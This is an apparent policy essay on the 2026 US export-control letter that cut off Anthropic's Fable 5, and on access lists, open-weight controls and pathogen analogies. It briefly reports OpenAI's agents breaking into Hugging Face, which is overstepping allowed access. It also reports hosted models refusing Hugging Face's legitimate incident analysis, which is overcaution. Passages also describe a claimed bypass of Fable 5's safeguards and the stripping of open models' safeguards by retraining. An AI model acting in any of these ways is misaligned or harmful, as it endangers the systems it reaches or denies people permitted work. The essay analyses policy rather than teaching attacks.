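At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, says Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply.

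The letter did not explain the danger. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* said that another company, reportedly Amazon, had claimed to have found a way around the safeguards, and that the administration had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model.

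Anthropic gave a different account that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said that in a demonstration it had reviewed, the technique exposed a few minor, already known software flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), later told a House committee that the government had made its own assessment. The government has not published it, so outsiders cannot judge whether it had better evidence than the demonstration Anthropic described.

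On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5, without a licence, to organisations named in an annex, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. On 30 June he lifted the remaining controls, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

The German broadcaster DW reported that, in return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The government thus gained a say over Anthropic's future models, although its order ten days before the shutdown had made such cooperation voluntary.

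### Export law inside the country

Lutnick could act quickly because BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment normally required for a regulation. BIS had regularly used such letters to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

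Export law can apply even when nothing leaves the country. Suppose Mara, the vaccine researcher, is a French citizen working in Boston. If a company there lets her see controlled technology, such as the design of an advanced chip, the law treats this as an export to France, called a deemed export, and may require a licence. The rule does not apply to US citizens or permanent residents.

This is a provision control because the company has to get the licence. Ilse, the printmaker, applies for her own acid licence and can answer the licensing office's questions. Under the June letter, a foreign user of Fable 5 could not apply for a licence herself and depended on Anthropic to apply on her behalf.

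Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. The first is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a BIS regulation that lets officials require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, including China and Russia. The law firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for that worry, but it found no precedent for applying the regulation to every foreign person worldwide, including French vaccine researchers.

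### Whether answering a prompt releases technology

Rozenshtein, a law professor, distinguishes three things Commerce might have been trying to control: the model's weights, the dangerous answers it can produce, and any use of the running model. The weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But they stay on the developer's servers, so a control on weights would affect only foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

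The dispute is therefore mainly about use. When Mara types a question and reads the reply, she never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that her exchange with the model hardly counts as one. BIS said in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release.

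Earlier BIS opinions also support Anthropic's side. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau advised that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring such access under export law. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if BIS already had the power to control remote access.

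The government's best argument is that a model's answers can themselves be controlled exports. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item. Just Security gives the example of someone in a restricted country who gets a model to write code for a missile guidance system. That person does not need the weights. If an American engineer emailed them the same code, few people would doubt that it was an export. It is hard to see why the law should treat the code differently because a model wrote it.

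This argument can justify blocking a user in advance only if the developer's filters cannot reliably stop such answers. Rozenshtein thinks the legal framework is plausible on its face, but he says a ban on all foreign access would depend on whether Anthropic's safeguards were adequate, which was the fact in dispute.

The letter fits the argument poorly. Lutnick restricted the two models as a whole and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build. Most answers, such as a recipe or a summary of a contract, contain no controlled technology. BIS has also said that potential access is not a release, and an answer that nobody has asked for yet looks much like potential access.

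Commerce could also cite distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that foreign laboratories copy its models' capabilities this way. If enough answers can reproduce a model, giving someone access to it may gradually give them the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay counters this argument by comparing models to ordinary software. An expert can sometimes work out a program's source code from its object code, the version a computer runs. Yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. By the same reasoning, the chance that someone could distill a model probably isn't enough to make access to it a deemed export.

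Many of these objections rest on regulations and opinions that BIS wrote and could change, so they are stronger against the June letter than against a new, carefully drafted rule. A court might still find that such a rule needed a new statute.

### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. It sued in Washington on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to vacate the order. Legion dropped the case once Anthropic restored access, as its lawyers confirm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Anthropic negotiated with the government instead of suing, so the next developer to receive such a letter will have no judgment to rely on.

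In *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires before officials identify an emerging technology for control. Kessler told the House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and that no such review was required.

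The Atlantic Council proposes requiring officials to make a written finding of broad, continuing harm before they suspend public access to a model, and to send it to Congress within 48 hours. An emergency order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. The time limit would not have helped in June, when the restriction lasted only 18 days, but a written finding might have helped by forcing the government to say what it thought the model could do. Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe deployments if Congress sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

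### How a nationality rule became a ban

The letter was aimed only at foreigners, but Americans lost access too. A shop that sells acid can check a customer's licence, but the developer of a hosted model often has only an email address, a payment card and an internet address. The internet address gives only a rough location, so a foreigner in Boston would look American and an American tourist in Paris would look French. Corporate accounts are harder to check, because the developer may know which company is paying but not which employee is using the model.

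A hurried nationality check would have left Anthropic exposed to penalties. If a developer had 100 million foreign users and its check correctly blocked 99.9% of them, it would still supply 100,000 people without a licence. Turning the model off costs the developer revenue but avoids the penalties.

A provision control that depends on something suppliers cannot check becomes a ban, because the only safe way to comply is to supply nobody. A rule-maker can avoid this by basing the rule on something suppliers can see, giving customers a document to show suppliers, or allowing time to build a check.

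Lutnick's second letter took the first of these routes. It replaced a nationality test with a list of approved organisations, which Anthropic could easily check. The list also covered those organisations' foreign employees, so nobody had to sort staff by nationality. But an organisation that officials had left off the list could not get Mythos 5, however well it would have protected the model.

Developers can also start asking about nationality. Mondaq reports that Anthropic updated its privacy policy during the episode to allow it to collect citizenship data. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. These checks would make a future rule workable, but millions of people might have to show a passport to use a model for ordinary tasks such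 as editing a spreadsheet. Nationality checks would also be a poor way to find attackers, since Karl would pass if he were American and Mara would fail.

Officials may not have minded the wider effect. They had already asked Anthropic to pause the release, and one told Axios that the model needed to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. If they wanted a complete shutdown, the nationality rule achieved it even though no law clearly allowed them to order one.

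### Legal duties on suppliers and users

Most other AI laws let developers choose their customers. These laws require developers to assess dangers, publish their safety plans and report incidents. Separate rules restrict particular uses.

| Rule | Start date | Who has the duty | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025 | Developers, with extra duties for the most capable models | Documentation; for the most capable models, risk assessment, security and incident reports |
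| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | December 2027 at the earliest | Developers, and organisations that use the systems | Testing by developers; human oversight and record-keeping by users |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Frontier developers, mainly the largest | Published safety framework, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Registration, safety framework, incident reports |
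| Illinois's employment law | January 2026 | Employers | No discriminatory use of AI; notice to workers |
| China's deep synthesis rules | January 2023 | Companies offering AI-generated content services | Checks on users' real identity |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Six companies, voluntarily | Internal controls, outside auditors, review by a board committee |

Among the laws in the table, the EU AI Act gives a regulator the most direct power over access. Under Article 93, the European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, and can fine a developer that fails to comply. The Act doesn't define which customers are acceptable, but the code of practice that developers can use to show compliance lists limiting access to vetted users as an example of a safety measure. A company could therefore use access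 tiers like Anthropic's and OpenAI's to help meet its duties under the Act.

The American state laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" AI laws (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2025, *AI executive order targets state laws and seeks uniform federal standards*). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so developers still have to comply unless a court blocks the law or Congress overrides it.

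None of the laws in the table requires an ordinary person to get a licence or register with the state before using a general AI model, and no major jurisdiction appears to have such a rule. New York's registration duty applies to developers. Illinois's employment law applies to some users, but it only restricts how they use AI at work. It resembles the rules on using pathogens, except that it covers even unintentional discrimination by employers.

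China comes closest to registering users. Its deep synthesis rules, which cover AI-generated text, images, audio and video, require providers to verify users' real identities, for instance through a mobile number or identity card. Providers may not let unverified users publish content through the service. A 2023 draft of separate rules on generative AI would have required users of generative AI services to provide real identity information, but the final version left that clause out.

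These identity checks differ from a licence because nobody decides whether it is safe to give the user access. Karl can pass by giving his own phone number. The check may deter him or help the police find him later, much as a register of acid sales would.

The White House accord does not specify who may use a model either. At a meeting on 3 December, the six signatories agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Folha de Pernambuco's *Gigantes de IA definem prazos para implementar acordo de segurança* reports that the controls will cover areas including cybersecurity and biology. These measures could reduce accidents inside the companies, such as the break-in by OpenAI's agents.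 But the accord has no legal force and sets no penalty for missing a deadline.

### White House influence over release lists

The White House has had more influence over early access than any of these laws give it. On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly lifted the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI limited access to its new GPT-5.6 Sol model at the administration's request. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that only customers approved by the administration could use it. OpenAI described them more cautiously, as partners whose participation it had "shared with the government". That wording doesn't say that OpenAI needed approval, but the company also said that this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default, which suggests that officials did more than receive a list.

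In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the White House was dictating which companies could have the newest models. CNBC's report, reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), linked this to Gold Eagle, a new government programme that works with private companies to find and fix software flaws. One source said the government would have to explicitly approve the partners for future releases. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said that the companies releasing the models alone decided the timing and scope.

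Both accounts could be partly right. The June order does not legally require developers to ask for approval. But Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they do not follow the order's process. After what happened to Fable 5, a developer might well treat a request as an instruction.

The administration and the companies agreed on the full review framework by early August, but the White House did not publish it. Fortune reported that the public and much of the industry did not know which models it covered, what its thresholds were or who the trusted partners were. Developers that release their weights for anyone to download are exempt, according to TechCentral.ie. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and called the process "productive". CBS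 News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* noted that neither side had to release the results.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published test could show attackers which capabilities the government fears most, but that does not explain hiding how a company becomes a trusted partner. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as one of the most sought-after tickets in corporate America and said nobody outside the administration seemed to know how it worked. Large companies with staff in Washington can ask officials directly, but a small hospital or a new security firm usually can't.

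The lists may also hold back American users more than attackers. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July, CNBC reported that it had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. Sacks, who had defended the June letter, warned that other countries would not follow American rules. A delay still gives defenders time to fix their software, but it helps less if attackers can soon get a similar model elsewhere.

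By October, officials were known to be involved in at least one part of the process, because Anthropic was reviewing every new application for its highest access tier with them. The commitments reported from the December meeting covered auditors, boards and internal controls, but not how officials choose trusted partners. Britain tells people what they must show to get a licence for strong acid, but an American hospital seeking early access to a new model had no comparable public rules to consult.

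## Open-weight models: what can be controlled after release

The federal review of new AI models exempts developers that publish their weights, although these developers are the least able to correct a mistake after release. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 on the day it received the government's letter, but nobody can do this once people have downloaded a model's weights.

### The decision to publish

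According to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July. During those eleven days, the company could still have run more tests, delayed the release, or offered the model only from its own servers. Once the weights were out, anyone could copy them, run them on their own machines and keep them forever.

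If Karl, the would-be attacker, downloads K3 and runs it on his own hardware, Moonshot cannot see or log his questions, as The Counterfactual's *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* points out.

If K3 refuses to help, Karl can retrain it on examples of a model complying with such requests. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites research from May 2026 showing that people can remove an open model's safeguards quickly and easily. Karl may not have to do this himself, because once one person posts a version without safeguards, others can download it. If Moonshot publishes a safer version later, Karl can still keep the old one.

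K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. That gives Moonshot some influence over firms that openly sell access to the model, but none over Karl, who can ignore the licence.

The decision to publish is therefore the last point at which a provision control can cover every user. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes a ban on open models but supports requiring their developers to reduce foreseeable risks. In July 2026 Anthropic proposed mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently powerful models, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026). The firm considers Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible but warns that restrictions may favour large AI companies such as Anthropic.

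Blocking a release is a bigger step than testing a model. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* accepts that the irreversibility of a release is the strongest argument for blocking it, but argues that doing so should require extraordinary evidence. It argues that a release should be blocked only when safeguards in products and rules on their use could not prevent a serious danger in time.

The United States could do little to enforce a testing rule on a Chinese company that publishes its models from China. China's government could control whether the company publishes them, and on 16 October 2026 it proposed adding advanced AI models to its list of export-controlled technologies. The Indian Express' *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* says the controls would cover a model that met any of several criteria, including a top-ten global ranking or more than two trillion parameters.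 Developers would need a licence to transfer the technology abroad, although widely adopted open models would get one automatically.

China's draft AI export controls do not cover access through websites and programming interfaces, according to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. They would therefore restrict the release of model weights, which a developer cannot reverse, but not hosted access, which it can withdraw. Safety may not be the main reason, since hosted access also keeps foreign users dependent on Chinese providers. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says it is unclear what counts as exporting a model. A temporary duty to register transfers took effect immediately, while the public consultation on the permanent rules ran until 15 November.

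### Websites that distribute weights

A law could require websites that host model files to test new uploads, remove dangerous ones, or check who downloads them. A site can examine a file, see which account posted it, and record who downloads it, but it can't record what downloaders do with it.

Such a duty works best before the first download. After that, removing the file from one site leaves copies on foreign sites, file-sharing networks and private drives. The site may also miss an altered copy on its own pages, because changing one of the model's billions of numbers gives the file a new digital fingerprint.

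Sharma reports that the Trump administration was considering an executive order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. She doubts that a true ban on downloads would be lawful. She also notes that every restriction Congress has enacted works through the government's own purchasing; one, for example, orders the removal of DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems.

### Companies that rent out computing power

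Many people who use open models never download them. Any company with servers can run an open model and sell access to it, and Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* names Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks among the firms able to do this. These companies can filter requests and close accounts, just as the developer of a hosted model can. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access are often in the best position to act. Requiring them to act would protect against people who want convenience, but a determined attacker could run the model himself.

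He might rent computers to do so. The cloud company then knows who is paying, which processors he has rented and for how long, but usually not what he is computing. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identities of foreign customers and report those who trained large AI models that could help with malicious hacking.

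The rule never took effect. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting duty in January 2025. That month, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the Commerce Department issued narrower guidance on what cloud companies should watch for when they train an advanced model for a foreign company's American subsidiary and hand over the weights.

Even a binding rule would have a basic limit. If Karl and Nadia, the penetration tester, use K3 to write the same exploit, the processors carry out the same multiplications, which don't show that only Nadia has the hospital's permission. Weeks of heavy processor use may reveal that a customer is training a large model, but processor use doesn't reveal what someone wants from a finished one.

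Customer checks can still keep out companies under sanctions and leave a record for the police. They would miss customers with clean identities, foreign cloud companies the rule doesn't cover, anyone who owns enough hardware, and specialised models that take little compute to train, such as CodonBERT.

### Chip sales and chips that check their users

A chip seller knows the buyer, the quantity and the stated destination. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a registry that would track chips from the factory to the user, and identity checks on buyers of computing power. The measures are meant to stop dangerous models from being trained, which could prevent future releases. They would do much less to control a model that has already been released, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

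The evidence on chip controls is mixed. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that American controls have limited the computing power available to Chinese companies, but they did not stop DeepSeek from releasing a strong, cheap model. Buyers can also avoid sales controls by renting chips. According to American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls*, foreign companies affiliated with American adversaries have accessed restricted chips through the cloud, a gap the Remote Access Security Act is meant to close.

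*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes controls on AI chips that would continue after the sale. Each chip would sit in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that can monitor everything going in and out. That processor could check the chip's approximate location or require a current licence for large computations. It could also disable the chip if the owner skipped a regular update, due perhaps every three months.

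The same hardware could let a developer distribute an encrypted model that runs only on approved chips, with its safeguards in place. Users would get private access without being able to copy or alter the model. This is a promising alternative to open release, but it cannot recover weights that a developer has already published unencrypted. Petrie and colleagues also expect early versions to compromise on security, and existing chips would lack the extra processor.

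### Materials that a model cannot supply

Some harmful projects require physical materials or laboratory services. If someone wants to make a pathogen, DNA sellers can screen their order, and chemical suppliers and contract laboratories can question them, whichever model they used. These checks miss material that the person steals, makes or buys from a seller who doesn't screen orders.

Hacking rarely involves such a supplier, so the burden of stopping Karl falls largely on the target.

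### Where export controls can still work

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help after publication if the government applies them at the right points. A summary in Dog Shirt Daily's *Off to Cause a Kerfuffle* names two such points, the supply of computing power and the services that help users customise models. Khawam thinks controls on the weights themselves face legal and practical obstacles.

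One legal obstacle is that American export rules do not cover "published" software and technology. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a control on the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The control excluded published models, although WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) notes that whether a model counted as published could depend on its licence.

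The 2025 rule did cover some models that people built from published ones. According to the National Law Review, it covered them only if the additional training used more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations, or more than 25% of the operations used to train the most advanced open model, whichever was higher. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that, so the rule would not have covered Karl's retrained copy. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the wider rule, and in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, recorded in June 2026, the former official Chris McGuire said the Trump administration was not enforcing the model controls.

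Many of the strongest open models come from China, which makes control harder in practice. American export law can stop an American company from sending weights abroad, but it can't easily stop a Chinese model's weights from moving between two other countries.

Customisation services are a more useful place for a control than the weights. A company that retrains a model for a customer may see the training data, which can reveal much more about the customer's purpose than a chip order does. If the data includes thousands of examples of working exploits, the company should ask why, though the customer may turn out to be a security firm. But the control would not cover people who retrain models themselves.

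Both of Khawam's points are better suited to foreign organisations with large projects than to lone attackers. If Karl is an American working at home, he exports nothing. Requiring cloud companies to check domestic customers would take a different law.

The Center for Health Security (2024) suggested a narrower use of export law. It asked the government to consider future controls on open models with worrying biological capabilities, such as the ability to make it much easier to create viruses that could start pandemics. Controls based on capability could cover small models that a computing threshold would miss, but officials would have to act before a model was released.

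Khawam expects open-weight models to remain widely available whatever the United States does. He wants officials to work out before the next crisis what their existing powers can achieve, so they don't have to improvise again as they did with Anthropic in June.

### How long a control on hosted models lasts

If open models remain available, a control on a hosted model mainly delays access to dangerous capabilities until an open model has them too. Uren reports that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put the leading open models four to seven months behind the frontier, depending on the measure.

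American government testers found similar gaps, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. In May they judged DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. In July they found another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier.

These figures suggest that a control on a new hosted capability lasts roughly four to eight months. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, so an open model of similar ability would be due between August and December. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the same calculation gives January to May 2027.

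Averages like these can mislead. An open model may match a closed one on general tests but be much worse at finding software flaws, or the reverse. The gap also changes whenever either side releases a model, and Kimi K3 appears to have shortened it soon after the British measurements. Even if an open model scores as well as a closed one, it may be less useful to Karl if he can't afford the hardware to run it.

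The published gap also measures the models' abilities, whereas Karl cares about what each will do for him. The public version of Astra refuses to create exploits, so a weaker open model without safeguards could be more useful to him months before any open model matches Astra's full ability.

Defenders need to compare the gap with the time they take to repair their systems. If a hospital needs nine months to replace vulnerable software and an equivalent open model appears after six, the hospital is exposed for three months. A software company that issues a fix within a week gains much more from the same delay.

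The gap may also widen or narrow. China's export rules could slow new releases, and tighter chip controls could slow training. American companies attribute much of the Chinese progress to distillation of their models, but Dean Ball, now at OpenAI, said he did not think distillation could explain away K3's performance. If he is right, stopping it would widen the gap less than those companies hope.

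### What openness gives defenders and researchers

Hugging Face's response to the July break-in by OpenAI's agents is a strong example of how open models can help defenders. Its staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, including real attack commands. According to Uren, hosted models blocked the work because their developers could not tell whether the user was an attacker or a victim. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware, which kept its sensitive data in-house, and finished in hours work that usually takes days.

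Verified access could solve part of this problem if a company gets approval before an attack. It wouldn't help a victim who first applies during an attack or who cannot send the data to anyone else. But the case also depended on a company with capable staff and suitable hardware.

Openness also lets researchers inspect and modify a model without asking its developer. The Manhattan Institute adds that competition between hosting companies pushes prices towards the cost of computing. It proposes that American developers publish capable models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. In return, they would be protected from antitrust law when they cooperate on security.

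Another reason for openness is that it spreads power. At the G7 summit in June 2026, President Macron of France warned of the damage if the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next. A downloaded model cannot be turned off remotely, but Sharma cautions that countries can still come to depend on the developer's next release and on the chips and cloud services used with the model.

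R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one supplier controls a capability or only determines who can get it easily. If a good open substitute takes several months to appear, the restriction may keep attackers from the capability until then. Afterward, it may mostly inconvenience people like Nadia.

### Could the law regulate possession of weights?

After a model's weights are published, only a rule on possession would cover everyone who has them. Such a rule could require holders to register, as laboratories do for select agents, or to delete the weights by a fixed date.

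The number of holders makes this very hard to enforce. Alibaba's Qwen models have passed one billion downloads, according to the *National Law Review* article. One company may download the same file thousands of times, but even if only one download in 1,000 represents a separate holder, there would be a million holders. At the select agent program's 2024 pace of 196 inspections, visiting them all would take about 5,000 years.

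Finding undeclared copies would be harder still, because weights have no smell, need no freezer and fit on a portable drive. Honest companies would register their copies, but the police would have to search private computers to find Karl's. Lawmakers would also have to decide how much someone must change a model before it no longer counts as the listed one.

A narrower rule could require only organisations that run the most capable open models at large scale to keep safeguards in place and monitor use. There are fewer of them, and their data centres are hard to hide. The rule would cover most commercial use but not private users, whose number will grow as hardware improves.

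The law could instead ban models built for a harmful purpose. In February 2025 the British government proposed making it a crime to possess AI tools designed to generate sexual images of children, punishable by up to five years in prison. Such a ban affects few legitimate users. It is much harder to write one for general-purpose models, because the same model can be used to write an exploit, repair the flaw it targets or summarise a contract.

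In the United States, controls on releasing model weights also raise the problem of free expression. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. For a licence to publish, those protections would normally be clear criteria, a quick decision and prompt review by a court.

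In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The case for protecting model weights is weaker, because nobody can read billions of numbers as an argument. But researchers publish weights to share their work, and a court might protect that. If weights count as speech, a ban on possessing them could be harder to defend than a control on publishing them. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state could not punish a man merely for keeping obscene material at home.

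As with unlicensed acid, a possession offence would let the police charge Karl if they found a listed model with its safeguards removed on his computer, without having to prove that he planned to misuse it. But Nadia, who tests hospitals' defences, would also commit the offence if she kept the same altered model without a licence.

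## Pathogen controls and AI access controls compared

A person needs federal approval to work with plague bacteria in the United States, but usually needs only an account or a download to use an AI model. Several proposals from 2026 would bring the rules on AI closer to those on pathogens. Whether they would work depends on how far AI models share the features that make pathogens controllable.

### Rules in force in late 2026

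The table describes American rules unless it names another place. "Empty" means that no general rule exists.

| | Pathogens | Hosted models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provision | Laboratories may send select agents only to registered recipients, with federal approval. Duties to screen DNA orders are still being phased in | California and the EU put safety duties on developers, and China requires identity checks. Developers otherwise choose their customers | California's and the EU's duties can apply before release. Empty for checks on who downloads |
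| Acquisition, including possession | Registration and FBI checks for select agents; a ban on holding any pathogen without a peaceful purpose | Empty | Empty for general-purpose models |
| Use | A ban on developing or holding pathogens as weapons | Mostly ordinary criminal law, such as the laws on hacking and weapons | The same as for hosted models |

Even where the table shows a provision rule for AI, the rule seldom concerns who gets access. California's SB 53 counts help with biological weapons as a catastrophic risk, as *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) notes, but it doesn't require developers to deny anyone access. No federal law requires developers to evaluate a model's risks before release, according to the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposal from the Future of Life Institute, which advocates for such a law. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility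 Model (MAIAM)* finds that companies' own safety frameworks also contain little about who may obtain a dangerous capability.

### Which control suits which item

Officials can put *Yersinia pestis* on a list, and a laboratory test can show whether a vial contains it. A possession rule needs both, because people must be able to find out whether they hold something restricted. Deciding which AI models belong on a list is much harder. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by its capabilities, without a fixed threshold, and notes that the boundary shifts with the tools and permissions a model has. A model that is harmless in a chat window may become dangerous once it can run programs on a network.

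Regulators have used computing power as a substitute for a list of dangerous models. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A developer can easily tell whether a model exceeds this threshold, but the threshold misses small specialised models such as CodonBERT. Developers can also test what a model does, which most users can't. The difficulty of listing dangerous models therefore favours provision controls for AI, while pathogens are well suited to acquisition controls.

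Growing a pathogen takes skill and equipment, while anyone can copy model weights. Officials can confiscate a laboratory's vials, so rules on possession are useful for pathogens. Nobody can recall published weights, so the best place for a control is the decision to release them. The developer of a hosted model can withdraw access at any time, which favours controlling provision.

Only the developer of a hosted model can observe use, so a provision control can continue after the customer has access only if the model is hosted. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had shut down several possible attempts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to CBS News. The scientists might well have passed a credential check, so monitoring probably detected attempts that an acquisition control would have missed.

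Monitoring also misses some people. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes University of Cambridge research on the militant group Boko Haram, whose members used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other AI tools for purposes that included designing explosive devices. The developers' policies prohibit this. Neither report shows what share of misuse the companies catch.

About 9,000 people are approved to work with select agents, whereas chatbots have over a billion weekly users. Checking a billion people for ten minutes each would take about 167 million hours, a year's work for more than 90,000 staff. There are far fewer developers to supervise. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares the published policies of twelve companies. Provision controls therefore suit everyday AI use much better. Acquisition controls are practical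 only for the much smaller group who want the most dangerous capabilities, such as the security firms in the highest access tiers.

Checks on customers don't cover insiders, who already have access. Pathogen laboratories have to vet their staff, but none of the AI rules in the table requires a government check like the FBI's for a developer's staff, even those who can access the weights. In both fields, insiders are a reason for a possession rule that binds the laboratory or the developer rather than every user.

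### The proposal for AI hazard levels

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned policy paper from November 2026, proposes something close to such a rule. It argues that the United States should treat AI as it treats nuclear materials, dangerous pathogens and weapons systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would work with the Department of Energy's laboratories and with defence, intelligence and health agencies to define hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months.

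The paper bases its proposal on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and on biosafety levels, which specify how laboratories should contain an organism. Each of the four biosafety levels requires more protective equipment and stricter procedures than the one below. Separate rules, the select agent rules, determine which scientists may have the organism. The paper borrows the biosafety levels' focus on containment. Federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to facilities and models, and would review safeguards while a model was being built. But neither Karl, the would-be attacker, nor Nadia, the penetration tester, would need a licence to use the model.

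Companies now measure danger in their own ways, a problem that a common scale would solve. *BioTIER* (2026), a study of when models should refuse biological questions, gives examples. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.8 did not reach its threshold for helping experts pursue novel biological weapons, but still applied safeguards because the model might help people with basic training pursue known ones. Google DeepMind put Gemini 3 Pro above an "alert" threshold and below a "critical" one. An outsider can't tell from these ratings which model would help an attacker more.

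Embedded examiners would also see risks that customer checks don't address. Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an examiner could have asked how the company had isolated its test. Early access matters most for open-weight models, because examiners would be there before anyone could download the weights.

The paper is less clear about enforcement. It proposes civil liability for companies that conceal serious risks, but in a section on military and intelligence AI, and it doesn't explain whether an examiner could stop a commercial release. The Future of Life Institute's proposal goes further and would require independent safety testing before a company uses or deploys a system. It would also ban the most dangerous systems.

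### Objections to the comparison

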